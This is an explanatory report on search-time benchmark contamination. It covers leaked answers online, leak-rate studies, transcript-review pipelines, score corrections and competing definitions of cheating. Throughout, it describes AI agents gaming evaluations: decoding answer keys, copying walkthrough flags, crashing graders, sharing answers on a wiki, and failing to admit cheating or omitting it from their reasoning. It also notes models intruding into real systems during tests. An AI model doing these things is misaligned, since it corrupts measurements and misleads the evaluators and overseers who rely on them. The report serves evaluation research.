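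A canary can serve as an alarm during a test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes hiding random strings where an honest agent has no reason to look. If the agent reproduces one, the evaluator knows that it looked there and can discard the score. BrowseComp's canary could work this way, because an agent that opens the encoded file will often leave the string in its transcript. The alarm would not stop the agent from reading the answers, and it would not go off if the agent found a plain-text copy without the string.

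## Where leaked answers lie and how often agents find them

Benchmark answers end up on the public web in plain text when researchers upload convenient copies of datasets, students post exam questions, or developers publish their agents' transcripts. Most of these people aren't trying to help anyone cheat, but an agent can then find the answers with an ordinary search. Several research groups have measured how often this happens.

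### Where the answers are

The most complete leaks are copies of the dataset itself, many of them on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and AI models. The site can preview a dataset on an ordinary web page, so an agent may not need to download anything. One agent that Pang and colleagues studied guessed which benchmark its question came from, reasoned that the benchmark's data file might include the answers, and found the answer to its question there.

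*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents on nine benchmarks, describes similar cases on AssistantBench, which tests agents on multi-step web errands. The researchers used a language model to search the transcripts for shortcuts and found eight cases in which an agent had come across the reference answer, either on Hugging Face or in a research paper.

Research papers that print sample questions with their answers may also describe how other agents tackled them. Pang and colleagues found an agent reading about another agent's successful second attempt at the question it was trying to answer. In a different run, the agent asked its page-reading tool to find the "ground truth answer" in a paper. People who study leaks also have to avoid revealing answers, and Han and colleagues blacked out the answer in their illustration of a leak.

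A paper can also contain the answer to a question that was based on it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 494 successful runs by GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Frontier Science, OpenAI's science benchmark. They flagged 331 of the runs, or 67%. In most of these, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

Runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, and the others scored 0.403. Shao and colleagues treat the difference, 0.447, as the amount by which the source paper inflated the score, but some of it may arise because runs that find the right paper are also better in other ways. The papers were public before the benchmark existed, so nobody had leaked anything in these cases.

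Programming benchmarks have the same problem, because many of their tasks come from real faults whose fixes are already public. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), for example, asks agents to diagnose faults in distributed systems (programs that run across many machines). In early runs, agents retrieved the later fix instead of diagnosing the fault. The names of their working folders included the number of the original fault report, which they could search for. The developers then deleted the later changes from the project history and renamed the folders. Code-sharing sites also host discussions of the benchmarks, such as the thread in which a user corrected the spelling of a BrowseComp answer.

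Exam questions spread even more widely. Wang and colleagues list flashcard sites, homework-help services, collections of uploaded documents and preparation sites for American and Indian medical exams. A student who posts a question there is trying to pass the exam and has probably never heard of the benchmark that reuses it. The post's URL may not contain the benchmark's name, so a maintainer who wants these copies removed will have trouble finding them.

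Finally, agents can find answers in published transcripts, some of which also record whether the answer was correct. But outsiders also rely on published transcripts to discover leaks. Han and colleagues released their complete logs for auditing, but warned in the same paper that released logs can spread benchmark data beyond its original source.

Opening a page with the answer does not always change the result. In one run that Pang and colleagues describe, the agent searched for the exact wording of its question and found a dataset record with the answer. But it had already found the same answer on independent pages, so it might well have answered correctly without the record.

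### Hugging Face copies in 2025

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the first study of search-time contamination in August 2025. They tested three Perplexity search agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, which is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Perplexity suited the study because it lets outside users block sites, restrict a search to chosen sites and filter pages by date.

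Their detector, a few lines of code, flagged a question if the agent had retrieved any address that contained both "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name, such as "hle" for Humanity's Last Exam. As the researchers acknowledge, this misses copies on other sites or under unrelated names. Unrelated pages can also trigger it, because the letters "hle" occur in "athlete". A matching address also does not prove that the agent saw the answer to its own question.

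The detector flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (80 to 86 questions) for each of the three agents. The rates were 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. The paper's summary reports about 3% for all three benchmarks, which is too high for SimpleQA.

In one of the clearer transcripts, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in an uploaded copy of Humanity's Last Exam. The two differed, and it chose the uploaded answer.

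On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every flagged question correctly, but they also got about 93% of the other questions right, and there were too few flagged questions for the difference to be statistically significant. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the flagged questions, and if anything slightly worse.

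These comparisons are between different questions, which may differ in difficulty. If agents search more when a question is hard, the flagged questions will be harder than average, and that difficulty may offset the gain from a leaked answer. Han and colleagues therefore reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, to compare each question with itself. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. The rerun also revealed an effect on GPQA for Sonar Deep Research that the first comparison had hidden.

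A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the whole score by only about half a point. The researchers point out that OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but half a point is too small to reverse even that ranking.

They also ran all three benchmarks under five search settings:

| Setting | What the agent could search |
|---|---|
| Default | The whole web |
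| No search | Nothing |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face only | Hugging Face and nothing else |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release |

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled its score on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. Han and colleagues conclude that a large share of the useful evidence, and so potentially of the leaks, was on other sites. The experiment can't separate leaked answers in that evidence from the ordinary information a search agent is supposed to find.

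The date cutoff comes closer to separating them. According to the SimpleQA paper, knowledge from before 2024 is enough to answer every question, so an agent should not need pages from after the benchmark's release. But scores on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam were lower with the cutoff, which suggests that later copies and discussions were helping. This is not proof, because the cutoff also removes useful new pages unrelated to the benchmark. Perplexity's filter is also imperfect because some pages lack the dates it relies on.

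GPQA scores hardly changed in any setting, even without search. This is compatible with the drop on the flagged GPQA questions. They made up only about 4% of Sonar Deep Research's runs, so even a large effect on them would barely change the overall score.

All of these results are for agents from mid-2025. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the dataset previews. But in Anthropic's BrowseComp test, reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a readable copy of the encoded answers and, according to The Decoder, found one on Hugging Face.

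### Three levels of leak in medical tests

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published a more detailed study. They objected that matching addresses misses leaks on forums and exam sites, and that a page with a suspicious address may not contain the answer. To tell these cases apart, they defined three levels of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that suggests a benchmark or an exam site. The agent has not yet opened the page.
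- **Question-context leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question, or the passage behind it, without the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the correct answer.

The researchers detected metadata leakage with a list of address patterns. For question-context leakage, they found the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page shared with the question and divided its length by the question's length. If a question has 200 characters and the page repeats 150 of them in a row, the result is 0.75.

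Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether each page contained an explicit answer. The page had to repeat the question's text exactly and pair it with the correct answer, so a similar case about a patient of a different age did not count. When people checked the Medbullets results, they found that the judge had caught 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms, though the study recorded only ten such leaks on that benchmark. On MedQA, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real.

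The main experiment tested Tongyi Deep Research, whose transcripts are fully visible, on 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks. The table gives the results for explicit answer leakage. "Before" is the agent's accuracy at the step where it found the answer, and "after" is its accuracy one step later.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Before | After | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
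| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19% | 79% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% | 18% | 82% | 2.2 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 0% | 80% | 2.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 8% | 90% | 4.2 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 20% | 100% | 8.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8% | 48% | 2.5 |

MedMCQA stands out because the agent found explicit answers to 507 of its questions, about a quarter. The questions come from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Wang and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks leak more because people have had longer to copy and discuss them. Age can't be the whole explanation, since MedQA is two years older than MedMCQA and leaked far less. The agent also took about 16 steps per question on MedMCQA and fewer than seven on MedQA, so it had many more chances to come across an answer on MedMCQA.

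The rise in accuracy after the agent found a leak overstates how much the leaks helped. The researchers counted a step as wrong whenever the agent had not yet proposed an answer, so much of the low accuracy beforehand may only mean that it was still searching. The same agent also got 72% of the MedMCQA questions right with no web access, so it would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly without help.

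The "after" figures are also lower than the agent's final accuracy because some websites list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, so the agent sometimes chose the wrong option at first and corrected itself a step or two later. By the end of its runs, it had answered about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions correctly, compared with about 85% of the others. According to the paper's introduction, accuracy exceeded 95% after a leak regardless of difficulty, but on MedXpertQA, a harder test, the agent got only 17 of the 23 leaked questions right, or 74%.

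#### What the hazard ratios mean

The hazard ratios in the table come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long it takes until something happens to a patient. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer, and the clock counts its steps. Wang and colleagues used this model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

The hazard h(t) is the chance that the agent reaches the correct answer at step t, if it has not done so already. The baseline h₀(t) is the same chance when there has been no leak. Each x stands for one of the three levels of leak and changes from 0 to 1 when that leak happens. Each β measures how strongly that level of leak is associated with reaching the correct answer, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio.

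A hazard ratio of 2.3 would raise an agent's chance of reaching the correct answer at its next step from, say, 10% to about 23%, while a ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged. For explicit answers, the ratio was above 2 on all six benchmarks, though some of these estimates are very rough. The ratio of 8.9 for HLE-149, a selection of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, is based on five leaks and has a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 32.

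Seeing only a benchmark's name or a suspicious address did not reliably help the agent. The hazard ratio for this metadata leakage was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, ranging from 0.45 to 0.85. When the researchers compared whole questions, the agent did better on those with metadata leakage on four benchmarks and worse on the other two. The agent probably searches longer when it is struggling, and so sees more suspicious addresses on the questions it finds hardest. That would explain the low ratios without the addresses themselves making its medical answers worse.

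This is a reason for caution about any study that counts only web addresses, including the one by Han and colleagues. Their blocking experiment is better evidence than their count of flagged questions because it tested whether access to the site changed the answers.

On MedMCQA, the agent got 62% of questions right when it had found the question without its answer, compared with 84% when it had seen only a suspicious web address. But once it had found a question's wording, it was more likely to find the explicit answer later, with hazard ratios between 2.5 and 6.7 on four benchmarks. On HLE-149, there was too little data to show an effect.

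Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 points, with the largest effect on HLE-149. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions without any leak (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most about 2 points. The rest of the difference would have to come from the weaker kinds of leak, which did not reliably help, or from differences between the questions.

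#### Other agents and other search tools

The researchers also ran three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. They could not see these agents' full transcripts, so they compared the questions with the pages each agent had visited and checked the matches by hand. Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited pages with the question and its answer for 60 of the 100.

This rate is very high, but the leaks had little room to affect the score. Gemini Deep Research got 99% right with web search and 97% right without it, so searching of any kind, including finding leaked answers, added only two correct answers. The leak rate shows how exposed a test is, but the effect on the score also depends on how many of the leaked questions the agent would otherwise have missed, so the same exposure could matter far more on a harder test.

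Step Deep Research, a Chinese agent, had a leak rate of 9%, perhaps because its search tool favors Chinese pages and the questions were in English. Valyu Deep Research had no leaks. Its search tool seems to draw on selected collections such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, instead of the general web.

Wang and colleagues then tried Valyu's agent on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed abstracts. This time they found leaks on most questions, although their paper gives the rate as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 in another. A restricted search tool protects a test only if its collection excludes the material the questions came from.

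The study is limited as a comparison of agents. Medical exam questions are unusually easy to find online, so answers in other subjects may leak less. The researchers also gave the commercial agents only 200 questions in total, and these agents were expensive to test. Gemini Deep Research alone cost $200.

### Leak rates on BrowseComp

Agents find leaked answers to BrowseComp questions. Pang and colleagues published the most recent measurements in October 2026, covering five openly available agents. They first searched each transcript for requests to benchmark-related sites. A second model then checked whether the returned page closely matched the question, and they counted a leak only if both checks were positive.

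The leak rate was 2.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3.3% for Apodex-mini, 4.8% for BigBang-V1, 9.3% for XYZ-Aquila-mini and 11.2% for Agents-A1. The highest rate was more than five times the lowest, so one agent's rate is a poor guide to another's, even on the same kind of test. When the researchers closed off the leaks, the agents' overall scores fell by 0.1 to 5.1 points.

The Decoder gives lower rates for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87% for the team of agents and 0.24% for the single agent. Part of the gap may arise because Pang and colleagues counted every run in which an agent retrieved matching benchmark material, even if the agent didn't use it.

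Shao and colleagues audited 300 runs on a BrowseComp-style test that Tencent, the Chinese company where several of them worked, keeps for internal use. They flagged three runs (1%), none of which involved an answer from a public source. Their detector misses some cases (it caught 76% of the copied solutions in a hand-checked sample from Frontier Science), but 1% is still far below the 67% there. The difference fits the explanation that agents rarely find answers that nobody has put online.

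### Traces that agents leave behind

Anthropic noticed during its BrowseComp tests that agents can also change the web that later agents search. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each search query, with the query's words in the page's address, and search engines can index that page. If an agent types part of a benchmark question into a shop's search box, an agent in a later test may find the resulting page.

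An agent working on the invented question about the moss thesis might search a bookseller's site for "thesis mosses lighthouse keeper brother goalkeeper". The site creates a page for the query even though the shop has no such book. Months later, another agent working on the same question enters similar words into a search engine and gets the shop's page. The page shows that somebody has searched for this odd combination before, though it does not contain the title of the thesis.

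One of Anthropic's agents worked out that several AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle and left "cached query trails on commercial websites". An agent that reaches this conclusion has good reason to suspect that it is being tested.

The process resembles what biologists call stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment. An ant leaves a chemical trail, other ants follow it and add to it, and the colony comes to share a path without any ant giving directions. Agents that face the same benchmark question are likely to break it down in similar ways and use similar words, so their traces would tend to collect in the same places.

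The comparison is imperfect because ants strengthen a trail when it leads to food, whereas a shop creates the same kind of page for a hopeless query as for a good one. A later agent therefore can't tell from the page whether the earlier search succeeded. If earlier agents all made the same wrong guess, the many traces they left might even mislead the later agent.

Nobody has shown that these traces change benchmark scores. They could help an agent if a query contained a correct guess at the answer, or if they prompted the agent to look for the answer key. To find out, researchers would have to compare agents that encountered traces with agents that did not, on the same questions. The problem may still grow, because every new test on the open web can add more traces, and benchmark maintainers cannot control the shops that keep the pages.

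Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reported in September that agents had also shared answers to their assigned tasks on a public wiki.

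## How leaked answers are detected and scores corrected

After a test, an evaluator can search the transcripts for runs in which the agent reached a leaked answer, and correct the score. Reading thousands of long transcripts by hand would take too long, so evaluators narrow them down in stages. A program looks for suspicious web addresses and copied question text, an AI model reads the transcripts, and people check what the model flags. The evaluator then decides how to grade the confirmed cases.

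### The check on Humanity's Last Exam

Anthropic followed much of this pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with web search on Humanity's Last Exam. It gave the search and fetch tools a blocklist to check web addresses against during the test.

An evaluator can also search finished transcripts for suspicious web addresses and copied question text, as Wang and colleagues did. This takes little effort, but it would miss a translated or reworded copy of a question.

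Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review every transcript and flag those in which Opus 4.6 might have taken the answer from a page about the benchmark. This takes more compute than reviewing only the transcripts a program picked out, but it can catch leaks on sites missing from the list. Anthropic's staff read all the flagged transcripts and regraded the confirmed cases as incorrect.

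The result was 53.1%. On February 17, 2026, Anthropic lowered it to 53.0% because an improved version of the check found three cases the first version missed. Three questions out of 2,500 are worth 0.12 points. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't include the number of cases the first version caught, so outsiders can't work out how much leaks would have added to an unchecked score.

The company used the same procedure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an outside summary of the results. This time Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the transcripts. Changing the reviewer makes leak rates harder to compare between models, since a better reviewer finds more leaks even if the agents behave the same. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to revalidate the whole check whenever they change the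 reviewing model, because two models may respond differently to the same instructions.

### How much a leak adds to a score

The effect of leaks on a score depends on how many questions they affect and how much they help on those questions:

inflation = share of questions affected × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

Both accuracies refer only to the affected questions.

Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results on March 6, 2026. The team of agents had originally scored 86.81%, or 1,099 correct answers out of 1,266. An improved check flagged 11 of the correct answers as unintended solutions. Anthropic updated its blocklist and reran those 11 questions without the leaks, and the agents got eight right.

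11/1,266 × (11/11 − 8/11) = 3/1,266 = 0.24 percentage points

The team's total fell to 1,096 correct answers, or 86.57%.

For the single agent, the improved check found three more unintended solutions. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This assumes that the agent would have got none of the three right without the leak.

An evaluator could also drop the affected questions from the test. The choice makes a visible difference to the team's score:

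| Treatment of flagged answers | Team of agents (11 flagged) | Single agent (3 flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 1,099 of 1,266 = 86.81% | 1,063 of 1,266 = 83.97% |
| Questions dropped | 1,088 of 1,255 = 86.69% | 1,060 of 1,263 = 83.93% |
| Run again without the leaks | 1,096 of 1,266 = 86.57% | not done |
| Marked wrong | 1,088 of 1,266 = 85.94% | 1,060 of 1,266 = 83.73% |

Anthropic's two corrected scores therefore follow different rules. Each setup lost three answers, so the team setup's lead stayed at 36 questions, or 2.8 points. If Anthropic had marked all the flagged answers wrong in both setups, the lead would have shrunk to 28 questions, or 2.2 points.

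Marking all 11 answers wrong underestimates the team's ability, since it evidently could answer most of the questions by ordinary means. But this approach takes little effort and doesn't depend on how a second attempt goes.

Rerunning the flagged questions probably inflates the score slightly. An agent often comes across a leak, or goes looking for one, because its ordinary search is going badly. The rerun gives it a second chance on exactly those questions, but not on the 167 that the team got wrong the first time. A fair score for the team therefore probably lies between 85.94% and 86.57%. An evaluator could avoid the problem by resuming each flagged run from the step before the leak, with the leaked page removed. Rerunning all 1,266 questions with the new blocklist would also work, but would take far more computation.

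Dropping the 11 leaked questions is fair only if they are about as hard as the others. Without the leaks, the team got 73% of them right, compared with 87% of the rest. That suggests the leaked questions were harder, although 11 questions are too few to be sure.

These differences are small next to the sampling error from the choice of questions. For the team it is

√(0.868 × 0.132 / 1,266) = 0.0095

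or about one percentage point, and it is about the same for the single agent. Each of Anthropic's corrections is roughly a quarter of that, so neither changes the picture of how well Opus 4.6 searches. Sampling error can push a score up or down, however, whereas leaks nearly always push it up. They can also be much larger, as in the case of the agent whose BrowseComp score fell by 5.1 points when Pang and colleagues closed off the leaks.

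The Decoder reported rates of 0.87% and 0.24%, which cover all these unintended solutions, not only decoding. The two rates may not be quite comparable. Anthropic describes the single agent's three cases as additional ones that the original check had missed, so the 0.24% would exclude any cases caught the first time. Anthropic also applied the improved check only to the best-scoring single-agent setup, so some of the scores the system card charts at smaller token budgets may still include leaked answers.

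### CAISI's search through old transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, searched transcripts it had collected for other purposes. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports the results for several benchmarks. On two of them, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, agents had solved tasks by finding existing solutions. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the agent solves each one by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. Former competitors have posted walkthroughs of many of these puzzles online. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real faults in open-source software, and newer versions of that software contain the repairs.

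CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method. For each transcript, a reviewer model received three kinds of material:

- a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and an "other" category for anything unexpected
- the transcript, including the results of the agent's tool calls
- the original score and the intended solution

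Three different models reviewed each transcript, and each gave its reasons, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. CAISI reported only cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI counted it.

CAISI began with reviewers that were deliberately too suspicious because its staff could weed out false alarms later but worried about missing a type of behavior entirely, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. One early instruction was to flag any internet search. The reviewers also struggled to judge whether an agent had solved its task, and they raised false alarms on the hacking puzzles because puzzle makers hide flags in many ways. Giving the reviewers the official solution made them much more reliable. Similarly, a reviewer of a BrowseComp run could use the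 correct answer to find the page where it first appeared and check what kind of page it was.

The review found that in 0.3% of Cybench runs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs, agents solved the task with a solution they had looked up. Both rates come from very few cases. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases by OpenAI's GPT-5, one by its older model o3, and none by the nine other models. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag, and submitted what it found.

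On SWE-bench Verified, o3 successfully read a newer version of the code in two runs, and the four other models never did. Each model attempted 498 tasks, so o3's rate was 0.4%, four times the published average. An average across models is therefore a poor guide to a single model's rate.

The same review found agents exploiting faults in the grading in 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified runs and in 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent is supposed to attack a server through a particular known flaw. Some agents instead crashed the server by flooding it with data. In CAISI's tests, weak grading therefore inflated scores more than leaked answers did.

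CAISI labels all of these rates as lower bounds. The human check removed false alarms, but nobody read all the transcripts that the reviewers had not flagged, so the true rates may be higher. The rates also leave out failed attempts, which were much more common. In one part of the analysis, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

It is reasonable to leave out failed runs when measuring how much a score is inflated. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend first checking how often a behavior occurs in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the shortcuts are in failed runs, they can't have raised the score much.

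CAISI's rates also cover only models from 2025 or earlier. Cursor found a far higher rate for a later model on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark.

### Missed cases

To estimate how many leaks a check misses, an evaluator needs transcripts in which people have already found the leaks. On one medical benchmark, Wang and colleagues' judge model caught 83% of these leaks. If Anthropic's improved check catches a similar share, the 11 cases it found on BrowseComp would imply about 13 in total. Correcting for the two missed cases would lower the score by at most 0.16 points.

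Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a sample of the transcripts that the check did not flag. This works poorly when leaks are rare. Suppose someone reads 100 of the 1,255 unflagged BrowseComp transcripts and finds no leaks. At the 95% confidence level, there could still be up to about 36 leaks among the 1,255, over three times as many as Anthropic found.

For rare behavior, the same researchers suggest running a broader check first and having people read everything it flags. They give the example of flagging all internet use to catch answers found online. Browsing agents use the internet in every run, so the check for them would have to be narrower, such as flagging any visit to a dataset-hosting site or any mention of a benchmark.

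Simple word searches are unreliable on their own. Dubois and colleagues searched cybersecurity transcripts for refusals using phrases like "sorry" and "not able", and missed clear refusals that were worded differently. A search for "BrowseComp" would probably have found the runs in which Opus 4.6 looked for the answer key, because the model searched for the benchmark by name. But the same search could miss an agent that comes across an answer on a homework site, because that agent has no reason to mention a benchmark.

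Reviewer models also tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. Dubois and colleagues advise splitting long transcripts into parts. However, splitting can hide a leak, because the agent may open a page in one part and use its answer in another, so that neither part looks suspicious alone.

An agent's written reasoning, and its answers when asked what it did, may not reveal cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined both in its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it analyzed attempted to cheat in some runs. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Often their reasoning didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action where it attempted to cheat, because it decides for itself how much to write at each step. In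 Anthropic's single-agent BrowseComp test, Opus 4.6 ran with its thinking mode switched off, so a reviewer had to rely mostly on its searches, the pages it opened and the programs it ran.

The reviewer can also be biased. Dubois and colleagues note that models used as graders sometimes favor their own work or that of similar models. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review Claude Opus 4.6, while CAISI combined three different models. There is no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 favored Opus 4.6, but the human check would not have revealed such a bias, because Anthropic's staff read only what Sonnet 4.5 had flagged.

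Critics object that using models as reviewers repeats the problems of the original test, because the reviewer must be evaluated too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behavior in a finished text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still a good reviewer. This is convincing for leaked answers, because the reviewer can point to the page and a person can check it, but less so for judgments about what an agent intended.

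Some scores are too low, but a review that looks only for leaks can only lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests customer-service agents, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that 13 models solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Evaluators who reread only the BrowseComp answers marked correct would never find a question whose official answer is wrong.

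### When outsiders can't see the transcripts

Companies run most of the tests in their launch reports themselves. Kirgis and colleagues complain that the public therefore has to trust the results "without evidence", and they want companies to release the transcripts routinely. The maintainers of SWE-bench already host transcripts for the entries on their leaderboard. When someone discovered that agents could read future repairs in a project's history, others could use the transcripts to check how much this had affected older results.

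Published transcripts also show differences in how evaluators run a test. CAISI had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had not. The benchmark's documentation had no clear rule on this.

Without transcripts, outsiders can check much less. Readers of the Opus 4.6 system card can redo the arithmetic of the BrowseComp correction, but they would need the 11 transcripts to judge whether each solution was unintended. Wang and colleagues could count the questions for which a commercial agent had opened a leaked answer, but they could not see whether the agent had changed its own answer after reading it. They therefore had little evidence for the second half of the formula, the difference in accuracy.

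Outsiders can try to repeat the test instead. Anthropic publishes a recipe for running its agentic search benchmarks with the settings from its system cards. One setting keeps search results and fetched pages on the isolated machine where the agent's programs run, and leaves them out of the response to the user. The response still includes the agent's text, its tool calls and the output of its programs. Anyone who wants to match pages against the questions has to change that setting or save the pages separately. A new run also can't show what the agent found the first time, because the web may have changed.

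Companies have reasons to withhold transcripts, which can contain benchmark answers, trade secrets or private information. Kirgis and colleagues think that redacting transcripts and limiting access to independent evaluators can together address these concerns. For leaked answers, limiting access seems better than redaction, because a reviewer can't confirm a leak if the answer is blacked out.

CAISI suggests that evaluators could share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or at least publish their settings and review methods. A subset helps reviewers check how a company ran its test, but is poorly suited to finding rare leaks. A random tenth of the team's BrowseComp transcripts would contain, on average, about one of the 11 flagged runs. Independent reviewers would learn more from all the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest.

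## When using a found answer counts as cheating

Claude Opus 4.6 broke no stated rule when it decoded BrowseComp's answers. Whether it cheated depends on the definition, and two government testing bodies have published different ones. CAISI, the US center, defines cheating by its effect on the measurement, while AISI, the British institute, defines it by the rules of the task.

### Two definitions

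Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, so that the solution "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide it into solution contamination, where the model gets information that reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where it exploits a fault in the automatic scoring.

A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a rule. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, explains in an accompanying page, *Background*, that it considers only the evaluator's intent and doesn't try to judge whether the model understood it. One reason is fairness, since a loophole in a test puts models that don't use it at a disadvantage.

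By this definition, both successful BrowseComp runs were cheating. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well an agent finds obscure facts, but an agent that decodes the answer gets the same mark as one that researches it. CAISI also asks whether the information would be available in the realistic setting that a test imitates. Someone who needed the title of the moss thesis might find a botanist's blog post about it, but not an encrypted file made to grade the question.

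AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues its goal through a shortcut or unintended route that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. This definition suits the institute's hacking tasks, which have written limits. In the BrowseComp test, nobody had told the model to stay away from the answer key, so it cheated under this definition only if a task's scope can include limits that nobody wrote down.

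*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training models for cybersecurity, includes a more cautious rubric for auditing transcripts, under which looking up an answer counts as cheating only if the task's policy doesn't allow the source. A reviewer who can't see the policy, or can't reach a conclusion from the evidence, should record "uncertain". The BrowseComp runs would probably get that label.

The definitions also differ on failed attempts and accidental finds. A written rule would remove most of the disagreement:

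| What the agent does | CAISI | AISI, no rule on sources | AISI, rule against answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodes the key and submits the answer | Cheating | Disputable | Cheating |
| Looks for the key and fails | Unsuccessful cheating | Disputable | Attempted cheating |
| Opens a leaked answer by chance and uses it | Cheating | Probably not cheating | Cheating |

In the changelog of Opus 4.6's system card, Anthropic says that an improved "cheating detection pipeline" found three more "instances of cheating" on Humanity's Last Exam, and that a pipeline with the same name found "unintended solutions" on BrowseComp. The choice of words doesn't seem to depend on how deliberate the act was. An agent can come across a page about Humanity's Last Exam by accident, whereas the BrowseComp cases probably include the two in which the model went looking for the answer key.

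Anthropic also used both terms on the same day in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The improved check found nine more unintended solutions by that model's single agent, three times as many as for Opus 4.6, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong whichever term it used, as CAISI's definition would require.

### Whether the case shows misalignment

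A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users want. An aligned model's score can still be invalid, for example if the evaluator left the answers in the model's working folder.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic does not consider the BrowseComp case an alignment failure. The model's task was to find an answer, and nobody had restricted its search. On this view, it followed its instructions more thoroughly than anyone expected, and the fault was in the test.

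The argument has some force because many users want an agent to try unusual methods when the obvious ones fail, and a programmer who asks for a fix is usually glad to get one that already exists. A model that invented restrictions for itself would often be less useful.

But a model that infers it is taking a test can also infer that the answer key is off limits. A student who may use the whole library during an exam knows not to copy from the examiner's marking sheet, even if it is on a shelf. Opus 4.6 had the information it needed to reach the same conclusion. It had already considered whether the question was meant to test if an AI would give up, so it was reasoning about what the evaluator wanted to learn, and reading the key would defeat that purpose. The encryption also suggested that OpenAI didn't want test-takers to read the answers.

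Anthropic's later work weakens the defense that nobody had set a limit. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Those prompts hadn't limited where the model could search either, and Anthropic had initially described the three incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it called the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued despite the possible harm. The BrowseComp case is much milder, since decoding a public file harms no outsider, but the lack of a restriction shouldn't settle the matter there either.

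The BrowseComp case therefore looks like a minor misjudgment by the agent as well as a fault in the test. The agent could have avoided most of the problem by saying in its reply that the answer came from a benchmark's answer key. A user could then have decided whether that was acceptable.

### AISI's study of five models

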